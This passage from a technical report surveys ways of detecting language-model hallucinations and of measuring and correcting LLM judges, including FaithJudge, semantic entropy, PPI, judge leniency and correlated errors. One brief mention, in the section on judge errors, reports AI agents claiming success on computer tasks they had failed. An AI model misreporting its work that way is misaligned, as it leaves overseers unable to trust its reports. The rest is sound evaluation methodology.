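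Tamber and colleagues got better results by showing the judge examples. Their method, FaithJudge, gives a language model the article, the summary being checked and the nine other summaries of that article, with the passages that human annotators had marked as hallucinated. With OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge, balanced accuracy on FaithBench reached 84.0%, compared with at most 68.8% for the same model without examples.

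| Human label | Flagged by FaithJudge | Passed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Unwanted hallucination | 322 | 74 | 396 |
| Consistent with the article | 27 | 176 | 203 |

Sensitivity is therefore 81% and specificity 87%. As the researchers added examples to the prompt, sensitivity rose markedly and specificity fell slightly. Adding examples also raised balanced accuracy on other tasks, from 81.6% to 85.4% on questions answered from supplied passages and from 75.1% to 85.1% on business descriptions written from structured data.

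The table leaves out summaries that annotators labelled "benign", meaning the added material was true, or "questionable". A support team that treats every unsupported claim as a hallucination can't leave them out. When Tamber and colleagues counted both groups as hallucinated, on a slightly smaller set of articles, balanced accuracy fell to 77.6%.

Two-thirds of the summaries in the table are hallucinated, and 92% of FaithJudge's flags are right. If it had the same sensitivity and specificity on the support assistant's answers, it would flag about 3,250 bad answers and about 12,800 sound ones a week, so only 20% of its flags would be right.

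FaithJudge also needs labelled answers based on the same source, which suits a leaderboard that gives every model the same articles. A support company could do something similar for its busiest help pages. For example, it could label about ten answers about refunds and show them to the judge whenever it checks another. A new page has no labelled answers, and the tests don't show whether examples from other pages would help as much. The judge models in these tests are well behind today's, so a newer one would probably do better with or without examples.

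### Checking open-domain answers on the web

When no document is supplied, the judge has to find its own evidence. SAFE, one of the methods that *ElementCheck* compares, uses a language model to split the answer into facts, write web search queries for each one and decide whether the results support it. VeriScore first removes statements that nobody could verify, such as opinions.

Searching separately for every claim is wasteful, because ten claims about one person may all lead to the same few pages. *EAVer* (2026) describes a checker that groups related claims and stores what it finds for reuse. EAVer and another tool, FaStFact, also skip the search when the judge model is already confident about a claim. This saves money, but a judge that has learned the same falsehood as the assistant may confidently approve it, which is the problem the search was meant to solve.

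OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report for that model's release, includes the full instructions for a checker of this type. OpenAI used the checker on answers to two public question sets, LongFact and FActScore, which ask for detailed accounts of people, places and topics. One instance of OpenAI's o3 model reads the question and the answer and lists the factual claims, up to about 100 of them. It leaves out fiction, lists repeated claims only once and replaces pronouns with names. It keeps the claims in their original order so related ones stay together.

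Software then divides the list into batches of ten and sends each batch, with the original question and answer, to another instance of o3 that can browse the web. It may run up to three searches per claim. It marks each claim "true", "false" or "unsure" and records the web addresses and passages it relied on. Seeing the original answer lets it catch some mistakes from the first step. If the evidence contradicts the claim as listed but not the original answer, it is instructed not to count an error.

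OpenAI used a separate grader, also with web access, for answers to prompts that resembled real ChatGPT conversations. To validate it, people independently judged the claims it had extracted and agreed with it on 75% of them. When OpenAI inspected the disagreements, it found that the grader tended to identify more real errors than the people had, which fits the evidence that reviewers miss many errors. Wang and colleagues also examined 20 cases where GPT-4 and human annotators disagreed about a summary. The annotators had missed ten hallucinations and raised one false alarm, while GPT-4 had missed five hallucinations and raised four false alarms.

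The 75% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the disagreements were missed errors and how many were false alarms. Inspecting only the disagreements also leaves out any false claim that both the grader and the people accepted.

A larger gap is that the people saw only claims the grader had extracted. If the grader omitted a false claim, nobody checked it, and the agreement figure was unaffected. Suppose an extractor lists 80% of the false claims in a set of answers, and the judge rejects 90% of those. The pipeline finds 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, of the false claims, but a test limited to the listed claims would give 90%. OpenAI's published instructions for the public question sets limit extraction to claims relevant to the question, so a false aside could be left out.

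To measure how many claims the extractor misses, someone has to list the claims in an answer without seeing the extractor's list. *EAVer* matches the extracted claims one to one with a reference list and lowers the score for missing claims and for extra claims that match nothing. In a spot check, reviewers who split each answer into claims before looking anything up have already written such a list.

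### Asking the same question again

If a team has neither documents nor a search tool, it can ask the model the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. Manakul, Liusie and Gales proposed this in *SelfCheckGPT* (2023), when GPT-3 was still in wide use. They expected a model to repeat facts it had learned but change invented details from one attempt to the next.

SelfCheckGPT draws *N* new answers to the same question. In one version, a language model then decides for each sentence of the original answer whether each new answer supports it. A "yes" scores 0, a "no" scores 1 and anything else scores 0.5. With *x*ₙ as the score against the *n*th new answer, the sentence's overall score is the average:

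*S* = (1/*N*) Σ *x*ₙ

A sentence scores 0.7 if 14 of 20 new answers fail to support it and the other six support it. The test passages averaged eight sentences, so checking one passage took 20 new answers and about 160 comparisons.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed a measure that gives one score to the whole question. They sampled ten answers and grouped them by meaning, putting two answers in the same group if each implied the other. "Paris" and "It's Paris" therefore count as the same answer. If *p*ₖ is the share of answers in group *k*, the semantic entropy is

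*SE* = −Σ *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ

Farquhar and colleagues describe a model that is asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets. It sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is wrong. If seven of ten answers name the first and three name the second, the entropy is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3), or about 0.61. It would be 0 if all ten agreed and ln 10, or about 2.30, if all ten differed. The formula uses only the sizes of the groups, so the entropy would also be 0.61 if seven answers were wrong and three right.

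A stable false belief passes for the same reason. If all ten answers name KRAS G12D, the entropy is 0, exactly as it would be for ten correct answers. Even a model that gives the same wrong answer only 95% of the time has about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of giving it in all ten samples. Drawing more samples would measure the model's consistency more precisely, but it wouldn't show whether the belief is true. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They aim to detect only what they call confabulations, errors that change arbitrarily between attempts, and exclude mistakes that a model has learned from its training data.

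They reported an average AUROC of 0.79 across 30 combinations of models and tasks. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Recent results are weaker:

- Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, tested semantic entropy with GPT-5.4 on seven data sets and got AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.62.
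- On question answering in *OpenHalDet*, Li and colleagues got 0.59 to 0.66 for semantic entropy and 0.63 to 0.74 for a version of SelfCheckGPT that uses an entailment model, with four open-weight models.
- *BEACON* (2026) reports 0.60 for semantic entropy and 0.58 for its approximation of SelfCheckGPT.

Perplexity, a measure of how low a probability the model assigned to its own words, is a better use of a small budget than repeated sampling. In *OpenHalDet*, it did better on question answering than either sampling method for all four models. It requires only one answer, though the model's provider has to reveal the probabilities.

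The results are weak partly because a model can give the same wrong answer every time. Pawar and colleagues found that when a model hallucinated, its sampled answers often all fell into one group, which makes the entropy zero. This happened for 39% to 99% of the questions on which the model hallucinated, depending on the data set. But some of those groups may have been too broad. The researchers grouped answers by a numerical measure of similarity instead of checking whether each implied the other, and two answers that differ in a single digit can score as almost identical. On a set of financial summaries, a variant that used the similarity scores directly instead of forming groups raised GPT-5.4's AUROC from 0.49 to 0.75, but it helped much less on several other data sets.

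A model's answers can also disagree without being wrong. One test question asks how many jurors sit in a criminal trial, and 6, 7, 12 and 15 are all accepted answers because the number depends on the jurisdiction. A model that gives each of them in turn has high entropy.

To turn any of these scores into a flag, a team needs a cut-off. Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, set theirs using questions that the model is known to answer correctly. For a new question, they calculate

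*q* = (1 + number of known-good questions scoring at least as high) / (1 + number of known-good questions)

If five of 199 known-good questions score at least as high as the new one, *q* is 6/200, or 3%. A team that accepts false alarms on 5% of sound answers would flag the new answer. The method can also combine several scores, using stricter cut-offs so that false alarms don't accumulate. It depends on the known-good questions being good, and the researchers identified those by how many words an answer shared, in order, with a reference answer. By that measure, "a refund within 60 days of purchase" is nearly identical to "a refund within 30 days of purchase". Controlling false alarms also doesn't help detect a false answer that the model gives consistently, because that answer still gets a low score.

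### Cost and delay

A check can run before the user sees the answer, on a sample of answers afterwards, or on test questions before release. This choice largely determines which methods are affordable. *FineVerify* (2026) prices its checks at $0.25 per million input tokens and $2 per million output tokens for GPT-5-mini, plus $10 per 1,000 web searches. At those rates, if the support company's judge reads 3,000 tokens for each answer, including the help page, and writes 500, each check costs about 0.18 cents. An open-domain check of five claims with three searches each would cost 15 cents in search fees alone.

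| When the check runs | Answers checked | Document judge | Search fees for a web check |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| On every live answer, per week | 100,000 | $175 | $15,000 |
| On a 5% sample, per week | 5,000 | $8.75 | $750 |
| On a test set, per run | 1,000 | $1.75 | $150 |

A judge would cost more if it reasoned at length before its verdict or reread the help page for every claim. Even then, checking every answer against its document would cost this company less than a day of a reviewer's time. Checking claims on the web costs more. In *VEX-Bench* (2026), which measures how hard it is to verify AI-written misinformation, articles from the cheapest models cost about 0.1 cents to generate and more than 20 cents to check. On average, searches made up about two-thirds of the checking cost. An answer with 100 claims, the most expected in OpenAI's instructions, could need 300 searches, which would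 cost $3 at *FineVerify*'s price.

Web checks are too slow for most live chats. *PeopleSearchBench* (2026), which tests services that find people by description, used web searches to verify the results. For each query, the searches took about 50 seconds, and the model took about another 20 to give its verdicts. Repeated sampling is quicker if the samples run in parallel, but Biswas and Vernier estimated that it costs five to ten times as much as the original answer and rejected it for monitoring. A document judge needs only one call, but it can't approve an answer until the assistant has finished writing it, so the user waits for the whole reply instead of watching the words appear.

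Microsoft's 2024 system used small detectors for live checks because Wang and colleagues found a GPT-4 judge too slow and expensive to run before each reply. GPT-4 rewrote the sentences the detectors flagged, and the system blocked answers that still failed. The GPT-4 judge checked copies of live traffic, where speed mattered less, and labelled training data for the detectors. In human evaluations on two sets of documents, the detectors' precision was above 50%, so a large share of the flags may have been false alarms. A live check needs to keep false alarms low because each one delays, alters or withholds a sound answer. Microsoft tuned its detectors to block less.

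A cheap model can also screen claims for an expensive one. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, an entailment model approves a claim at once if it is more than 99% confident that the evidence supports it, and a language model judges the rest. This saves money when most claims are plainly supported, as they should be in a support assistant's answers. But the language model can't catch a false claim that the entailment model has approved, so the team should include some of those approvals in its spot checks.

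Checks on past answers can run overnight, and a team that finds a serious error can still write to the customer. Before release, speed matters even less, and many checks can run at once. *PeopleSearchBench* estimates that running eight checks at a time would cut its full evaluation from 4.9 hours to about 1.2, without changing the number of paid searches.

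## Where judge models go wrong

A judge model can pass a hallucinated answer or flag a sound one, and many people who use judges measure neither mistake. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) cites a review of research on text generation in which fewer than 8% of the studies that used a judge explicitly validated it against human judgment. Even a team that validates its judge may report only how often the judge agrees with human labels. If few answers contain hallucinations, that rate can be high for a judge that detects none of them.

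### High agreement with few errors caught

A judge that passes all of the support assistant's answers agrees with the human labels 96% of the time but catches no hallucinations. The detection method in the first worked example caught 80% of the hallucinations, but because of its false alarms it agreed with the labels only 94.4% of the time. A team that chose by agreement rate would therefore choose the judge that passes everything. Cohen's kappa is 0 for that judge and about 0.51 for the detection method.

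A judge model can be too lenient even when its scores correlate highly with the correct ones, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the correlation unchanged. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 180 short science answers against ten-element checklists. Its totals correlated at 0.92 with the correct totals, although it credited about half an element too many per answer on average.

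### Leniency towards plausible answers

In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) measured how lenient judge models are. Fourteen models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. Each model then judged all the feedback, item by item. Each judge had instructions to find the student's mistakes first, then compare the program with a corrected version, and only then decide whether each item was valid.

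Human experts labelled the 5,973 feedback items from six of the models and found 453 (7.6%) invalid. Of these, 362 were incorrect suggestions and 91 referred to code that wasn't in the student's program.

Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid items but caught fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, a summary by the research group, calls this "rubber-stamping everything". Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid items, 53.5%, but it also accepted the smallest share of valid ones, 83.8%. More than a quarter of the invalid items got past all 14 judges. A judge that accepts 96% of valid items and catches 25% of invalid ones would agree with the experts about 91% of the time, slightly less often than a judge that accepts everything.

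A judge with these error rates would flag 1,000 of the support assistant's hallucinated answers and 3,840 of its sound ones. Together, these are 4.8% of all answers, close to the true hallucination rate of 4%, so the weekly figure would look plausible even though the judge had missed 3,000 hallucinated answers.

The researchers mainly wanted to estimate what share of each model's feedback was valid, and they tested several remedies:

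- The worst single judge was off by 17.6 percentage points for one model. A majority vote among all 14 judges was still off by up to 14.8 points, partly because 9.7% of the verdicts were missing or malformed. Repairing some of these cut the largest error to 4.8 points.
- A "minority veto", which rejected an item if at least four judges did, brought the largest error down to 2.8 points. It caught 30.9% of the invalid items, compared with 19.2% for the majority vote.
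- A regression used the human labels to estimate how often each judge wrongly accepted or rejected an item, and corrected for both. With labels for five models' feedback, its largest error on the sixth was 1.2 points.

The regression gives a better estimate of the rate, but it doesn't show which items are invalid. The veto flags individual items but still misses more than two-thirds of the invalid ones.

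Newer judges do much better at checking answers against documents. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (Selvam and Ghosh, 2026), a model changed one fact throughout a set of source passages, for example turning a 48% rise in attendance at women's basketball games into a 35% rise. GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash answered questions from the altered passages, and each then checked all the answers against the originals. They caught 78% to 91% of the answers that repeated the false claim, depending on which model judged and which had answered, but only 67% of answers that gave both the true and the false value. Some of the improvement over the Singapore results probably comes from the task, since comparing a number with a passage is easier than assessing advice about code.

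Other recent studies still find more wrong acceptances than wrong rejections. In *OSReward* (2026), where judges decided whether AI agents had completed tasks on a computer, wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections by three to one overall and by about two to one for the strongest judges. The judges relied more on the agent's own account than on the screenshots, so they tended to accept failed runs when the agent claimed success at the end. In *SLMJury* (2026), wrong acceptances made up 60% to 65% of the errors by the three best small judges.

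A judge can also be too strict. For *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge compared GPT-4o's answers to legal questions with official answers. It wrongly passed only 0.9% of all the answers but wrongly rejected 10.8%, including some that were correct but not specific enough. Ranking these judges by agreement puts them in the opposite order from ranking them by errors caught:

| Judge | Agreement with people | Errors caught | Sound answers passed |
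|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Passes every support answer | 96% | 0% | 100% |
| Illustrative judge based on Jain and colleagues | 91% | 25% | 96% |
| Legal judge in *Beyond Case Law* | 88% | 97% | 85% |

Errors were also more common in the legal answers (28%) than in the student feedback, which is another reason not to compare agreement figures across data sets.

### Missing knowledge

A judge without documents or a search tool relies on what it learned in training. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) reports that judges assessed other models' answers more accurately on questions they could answer correctly themselves. A judge that lacks the same facts as the assistant is therefore likely to be weakest on the same questions.

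A judge model can catch errors much more reliably in some subjects than in others. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?*, Kadotani, Nishida and Nishida (2025) had GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model, change one detail in true sentences, such as a musician's home country, and then asked the same model whether each sentence contained misinformation. It caught 22% of the false sentences when it answered at once and 58% when it reasoned step by step. Even with reasoning, it caught more than 80% of the errors about geography and companies but fewer than 40% of those about people and entertainment. Current models have learned far more facts, but a company's new refund rule still won't be in their training data.

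Gaps in a judge's knowledge can also produce false alarms about a whole topic. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, asked small open-weight judges for the probability that an answer was correct. With a strict cut-off, the judges accepted 54% to 92% of the correct answers about capitals of present-day countries, but only 13% to 45% of those about former states. One judge rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic because it gave the answer a 96% probability and the cut-off was 98%.

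These verdicts can do more damage if a team also uses them to train a model. When Yue and Vance rewarded a model according to that judge's verdicts, it learned to reply "I don't know" to 98% of the questions about capitals of former states that it had previously answered correctly. Its overall accuracy and abstention rate didn't reveal the problem. A team that monitors only its judge's total number of flags could also overlook a product that the judge nearly always flags, so it should break the results down by topic.

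Giving a judge the right answer doesn't always help. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) reports that judges often fail to follow a reference answer that conflicts with what they learned in training. The instruction to use only the help page is meant to prevent this, but a team should test it on the company's most unusual rules. To handle missing facts, *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) proposes a judge that can retrieve evidence or decline to give a verdict when it is uncertain.

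### Preference for its own or longer answers

The survey *From Generation to Judgment* (2024) lists studies in which judges favoured longer, authoritative-looking or well-formatted answers, and others in which they favoured their own answers. These biases matter most when a judge chooses between two similar answers. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) found the biases weaker on fact-related questions than on preference data, where the answers usually differed less in quality.

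Selvam and Ghosh looked for self-preference by comparing judges on the same answers, because some models' answers are harder to judge than others' and a simple average would mix that difficulty with favouritism. Judges caught planted errors in their own model's answers only 0.5 percentage points less often than the other two judges did, with a 95% interval from 2.7 points less often to 1.7 points more often. Gemini was 6 points better at catching errors in its own answers, but that result was exploratory.

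Vaugrante and Hagendorff found a possible exception. They asked ten recent models to judge answers by Gemini 3.1 Pro, and with every prompt, at least 96.6% of Gemini 3.7 Flash's errors came from accepting wrong answers. Gemini 3.7 Flash may favour answers from a related model, but it may also accept wrong answers from any model too readily. The study can't separate the two explanations because all the answers came from Gemini 3.1 Pro. Using a judge from another provider is a reasonable precaution, but there is only weak evidence that it's needed when the judge compares an answer with a document.

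It is less clear whether length still sways current judges on factual questions. Judging claims separately should reduce the effect, because the judge doesn't see the length of the whole answer. A team that judges whole answers can test for the effect by adding a few true, supported sentences to answers with known errors and checking whether the judge still catches the errors. It can run the same test with headings or irrelevant citations. *Time To Impeach LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested formatting and unsupported citations in this way, and found that small programs written to apply fixed criteria were less easily swayed than judge models.

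### Order and wording

When a judge compares two answers, their order can affect the verdict. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models 1,000 pairs of answers in random order, with a prompt designed to prevent bias. All nine still tended to favour whichever answer came first. Running every comparison in both orders reveals this bias. A judge that checks a single answer can't have it, but the wording of the instructions can still affect the verdict.

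To test the effect of wording, Vaugrante and Hagendorff had 60 judges grade 600 answers to very hard questions, with the verified answers provided. Each judge was a combination of one of ten models, one of three prompts and one of two levels of reasoning effort. Accuracy averaged 96.5% and ranged only from 92.7% to 98.3%. Longer prompts made the judges stricter but not much more accurate. Accepting a wrong answer accounted for 81% of errors with the shortest prompt and 52% with the longest.

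Changing the level of detail in the judge's prompt changed 2.5% of the verdicts on average. For the support assistant, that would be 2,500 verdicts a week, when only 4,000 answers are hallucinated. If the team rewrites the judge's prompt while updating the assistant, it can't tell which change affected the measured hallucination rate. It should first run the old and new prompts on the same answers.

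The choice of model mattered even more. On 124 questions where at least 90% but not all of the 60 judges agreed, GPT-5.5's errors were all wrong rejections and Gemini 3.7 Flash's were all wrong acceptances. The 96.5% accuracy may also be too high, because the researchers treated the majority verdict as correct whenever at least 90% of the judges agreed. A mistake that nearly all the judges shared would therefore have counted as a success.

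Asking a judge for one overall score instead of checking claims may also hide errors. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) tested answers with increasing amounts of false information added. Methods that checked explicit claims tracked the amount of error more closely than a judge's overall scores. Tamber and colleagues found the opposite for GPT-4o on summaries, so a team should try both on its own data.

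### Faults in the set-up

Some failures come from what the software sends to the judge. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, give an example from RAGTruth. A user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and the assistant replied that the supplied passages didn't contain enough information to answer. A judge that received only this reply did not flag it in three attempts. When it also received the passages, it found a range of $100 to $300 per square foot and flagged the reply.

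Kumar and colleagues at the company Hosho tested three judges on 1,100 human-labelled claims. The judges' balanced accuracy was 56.5% to 58.7% without the source documents, not far above guessing, and 77.5% to 79.5% with them. Claude Opus 4.8 cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest judge, but without the documents it was less accurate than any of the three judges with them.

Adding the wrong material can cause nearly as much trouble as leaving out the right material. On news summaries, the researchers varied what Gemini 2.5 Flash received along with the summary:

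| Material supplied with the summary | Sentences with errors flagged | Correct sentences flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 93% | 80% |
| The article | 84% | 31% |
| A correct reference summary | 95% | 85% |
| The article and the reference summary | 93% | 70% |

The reference summary left out many true details from the article, and the judge apparently treated those details as errors. On questions with a single correct answer, the judge's balanced accuracy was higher with a reference answer (91.9%) than with the source material (85.2%). Reference answers are therefore useful for test questions with one short answer but risky for summaries.

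Without the article, this judge was much too strict, while the judges in the Singapore study were too lenient. The instructions may partly explain the difference. Kumar and colleagues asked for a list of defects, which encourages the judge to find some, whereas Jain and colleagues asked theirs to label each item as valid or invalid.

Truncating the evidence does the most harm when it removes the text relevant to the claim. On RAGTruth, giving the judge only the three sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the source, preserved 98% of its sensitivity. Removing those sentences and keeping the rest nearly tripled the false alarms. A character limit that cuts off the end of a long help page could have the same effect. Giving the judge another question's source also caused more false alarms than giving it no source. The judge raised 20.9 false alarms per error-free answer with the wrong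 source, 12.4 with none and 7.5 with the correct one.

To catch these faults, a team can store the exact text the judge received and include it in spot checks. The team also needs to count missing or malformed verdicts separately, because software that treats them as passes will make the assistant look better whenever the judge fails.

### Why a second judge helps less than expected

If two judges made mistakes independently, a second one would be a cheap and powerful safeguard. In practice they often make the same mistakes. Kohli tested nine judges from seven model families on whether one sentence follows from another, using the majority verdict of 100 people as the correct label. The average correlation between two judges' errors, φ, was 0.391, where 0 means no correlation and 1 means that they err on exactly the same items. The number of independent votes that *k* judges are worth is roughly

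*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

For nine judges, this is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation would not raise it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The majority vote of a panel of nine judges was right on 72.0% of the items, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. On two other sets of questions, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Some of these items are ambiguous, so the answer most people chose may not always have been the only reasonable one. But the judges' errors were just as correlated on a task with clearer correct answers.

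Choosing models from different companies didn't solve the problem. The most strongly correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Newer models may not be more independent either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites research from 2025 suggesting that models' mistakes become more alike as the models get more capable. Yue and Vance found that when one of four judges from four labs rejected a right answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time.

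For the support company, suppose that two judges each miss 20% of hallucinated answers, and that the team reviews an answer if either judge flags it. If *p* is the share that each judge misses, the chance that both miss the same answer is

*p*² + φ*p*(1 − *p*)

If the two judges' errors are independent, both miss 4% of the 4,000 hallucinated answers, or 160. With Kohli's average correlation, both miss about 10.3%, or roughly 410. The second judge still cuts missed hallucinations roughly in half, from 800 to 410. But if each judge also flags 5% of sound answers, with the same correlation, adding the second judge raises false alarms from 4,800 to about 7,600 a week.

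Panels are more useful for cancelling biases that differ between judges. When Vaugrante and Hagendorff averaged three models' ratings of how toxic or positive a sentence was, the average deviation from human ratings fell by more than a third. For factual errors, a second check with different evidence or a different method seems more promising than a third language model with the same prompt. Kumar and colleagues found that a small entailment model caught about as many errors in RAGTruth answers as a language model judge, with a quarter fewer false alarms. On news summaries, which paraphrase their sources more, the entailment model was barely better than guessing.

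### Where judges do well

Despite these failures, a judge can be more thorough than a person in a hurry. Selvam and Ghosh had people review 25 cases where a judge had flagged an answer that didn't contain the planted error. None was a genuine false alarm. In some, the judge had found a different error, in others the automatic label was wrong, and a few were unclear. The judges' sensitivity of 78% to 91% is also higher than the 54% of planted errors that people caught in the study of student writing, though the tasks were too different for a direct comparison.

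Judges can also search for evidence on every claim. OpenAI's grader did this, and people agreed with it on 75% of claims. Some of its apparent mistakes were cases where it had caught real errors that people missed. A document judge can check every answer the support assistant gives in a week for about $175. Judges can also be consistent. All 60 judge versions that Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested gave the same verdict on 429 of the 600 answers, and reducing the reasoning effort changed only 2% of verdicts.

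These strengths don't carry over to every field. According to the review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), judges are unreliable at detecting factual hallucinations in clinical summaries. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), a model's grades for written answers in a Polish legal exam differed substantially from those of human examiners. The examiners found that professional-sounding text could hide serious errors in reasoning.

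A lenient judge can still help estimate a rate if its leniency is stable. In the Singapore study, human labels for just one model's feedback were enough for the regression to match the best voting method.

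## Using human labels to measure and correct a judge

A team has to measure a judge's strictness or leniency before correcting for it. Suppose the support assistant's judge has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, like the detection method in the first worked example. Only 3,200 of the 8,000 answers it flags each week are hallucinated, and it misses another 800 hallucinated answers. Its raw rate is therefore 8%, when the true rate is 4%.

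This judge's misses and false alarms cancel out when the true hallucination rate is 20%. Out of 100,000 answers, it would miss 4,000 of the 20,000 hallucinated ones and flag 4,000 of the 80,000 sound ones, so the total would be right by coincidence. Its raw rate is too high when the true rate is below 20% and too low when it is above. The raw rate also understates changes in the true rate. If the team halved the true rate from 4% to 2%, the raw rate would fall only from 8% to 6.5%, a drop of less than a fifth.

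### Correcting for sensitivity and specificity

Every flag is either a hallucination that the judge caught or a false alarm. The flag rate is therefore

flag rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving this for the true rate gives

true rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the support assistant, this is (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.75, or 4%.

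Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to judge models and adds a confidence interval. The paper estimates the share of correct answers instead of hallucinated ones, so sensitivity and specificity swap places there.

A team has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, which contains answers with both a human label and a judge verdict. When hallucinations are rare, small errors in specificity matter most. If the team estimates this judge's specificity at 96% when it is actually 95%, the corrected rate rises from 4% to 5.3%. Overestimating sensitivity by ten points only lowers it to 3.5%. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) likewise finds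 that false alarms cause most of the bias when the content being counted is rare.

The denominator, known as Youden's J, measures how far the judge is from guessing. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags hallucinated and sound answers equally often, which makes the correction impossible. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends checking J before trusting any corrected rate. The example judge has a J of 0.75. A lenient judge with 25% sensitivity and 96% specificity has a J of 0.21, so dividing by it magnifies any error in the numerator almost fivefold.

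The formula gives a negative rate when the flag rate is lower than the estimated false alarm rate, for example if the support team estimates specificity at 91% (a 9% false alarm rate) and the judge flags 8%. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) checked whether recommended items existed in a catalogue. For one catalogue, the estimate of how well the judge recognised missing items was based on three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets negative results to zero, which is a sensible way to report an impossible number but is not evidence that there are no errors.

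If a judge never flags anything, the correction formula can't give a defect rate above zero, however many defects there are. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied a food-ordering assistant whose automatic check passed all 100 conversations in one batch. People who read the conversations confirmed 23 defects. A judge model often described such problems in its notes, but the check responded only to crashes and failed hard-coded tests.

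### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) skips sensitivity and specificity and subtracts the judge's average error directly. Suppose reviewers label a simple random sample of 400 answers that happens to match the week's traffic closely:

| Human label | Flagged by the judge | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hallucinated | 13 | 3 | 16 |
| Sound | 19 | 365 | 384 |
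| Total | 32 | 368 | 400 |

The judge flags 8% of these answers, but only 4% are hallucinated, so its rate is four percentage points too high. PPI subtracts those four points from the flag rate for all answers:

true rate = flag rate on all answers − (flag rate in calibration set − human rate in calibration set)

This gives 8% − (8% − 4%) = 4%. The sensitivity-specificity correction also gives 4% from this table.

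The human labels alone give the same estimate, but the judge becomes useful when the sample is unrepresentative. Suppose the sample contains 20 hallucinated answers by chance, and the judge catches 16 of them and raises 19 false alarms. The labels alone give 5%. But the judge flags 8.75% of the sample and only 8% of the whole week's answers, which suggests that the sample has too many hallucinated answers. PPI gives 8% − (8.75% − 5%) = 4.25%, which is closer to the true rate.

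PPI can also make a good estimate worse. If the sample contains the usual 16 hallucinated answers but four extra false alarms (23 instead of 19), the labels alone still give 4%. The judge now flags 9% of the sample, so PPI gives 8% − (9% − 4%) = 3% and the sensitivity-specificity correction gives 2.7%, both too low.

A refined version, PPI++, limits this damage by giving the judge less weight:

true rate = human rate in calibration set + λ × (flag rate on all answers − flag rate in calibration set)

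With λ = 1 this is plain PPI, and with λ = 0 the estimate uses only the human labels. If the judge has checked far more answers than people have, the best λ is the share of flagged answers that are hallucinated minus the share of unflagged answers that are. Here λ is 40% − 0.9%, or about 0.39. Plain PPI counts each extra flag as one extra hallucination, although only 40% of this judge's flags are right. In the sample with 23 false alarms, PPI++ gives about 3.6%.

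### Precision now or robustness later

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares these methods mathematically and in tests. Its formulas give each method's standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance. The table applies these formulas to the support assistant, with human labels on 400 random answers and judge verdicts on all 100,000. The last column shows what happens if the true rate later rises to 10%, the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, and the team keeps using the old labels.

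| Method | Standard error with new labels (percentage points) | Estimate from old labels when the true rate is 10% |
|---|---:|---:|
| Human labels alone | 0.98 | 4.0% |
| Sensitivity-specificity correction | 1.52 | 10.0% |
| Plain PPI | 1.17 | 8.5% |
| PPI++ | 0.82 | 5.8% |

With new labels, the sensitivity-specificity correction is less precise than ignoring the judge, mainly because small changes in specificity have a large effect on the corrected rate. The 384 sound answers in the sample put specificity between 92.4% and 96.8%, and the corrected rate rises from about 0.6% to 6.3% across that range. Sensitivity is much less certain, between 57% and 93%, but the corrected rate falls only from 5.8% to 3.4% across that range.

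The confidence interval of Lee and colleagues takes both uncertainties into account, along with chance variation in the flag rate. The squared standard error is roughly

[*f*(1 − *f*)/*n* + (1 − *r*)² *Sp*(1 − *Sp*)/*m*ₛ + *r*² *Se*(1 − *Se*)/*m*ₕ] / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)²

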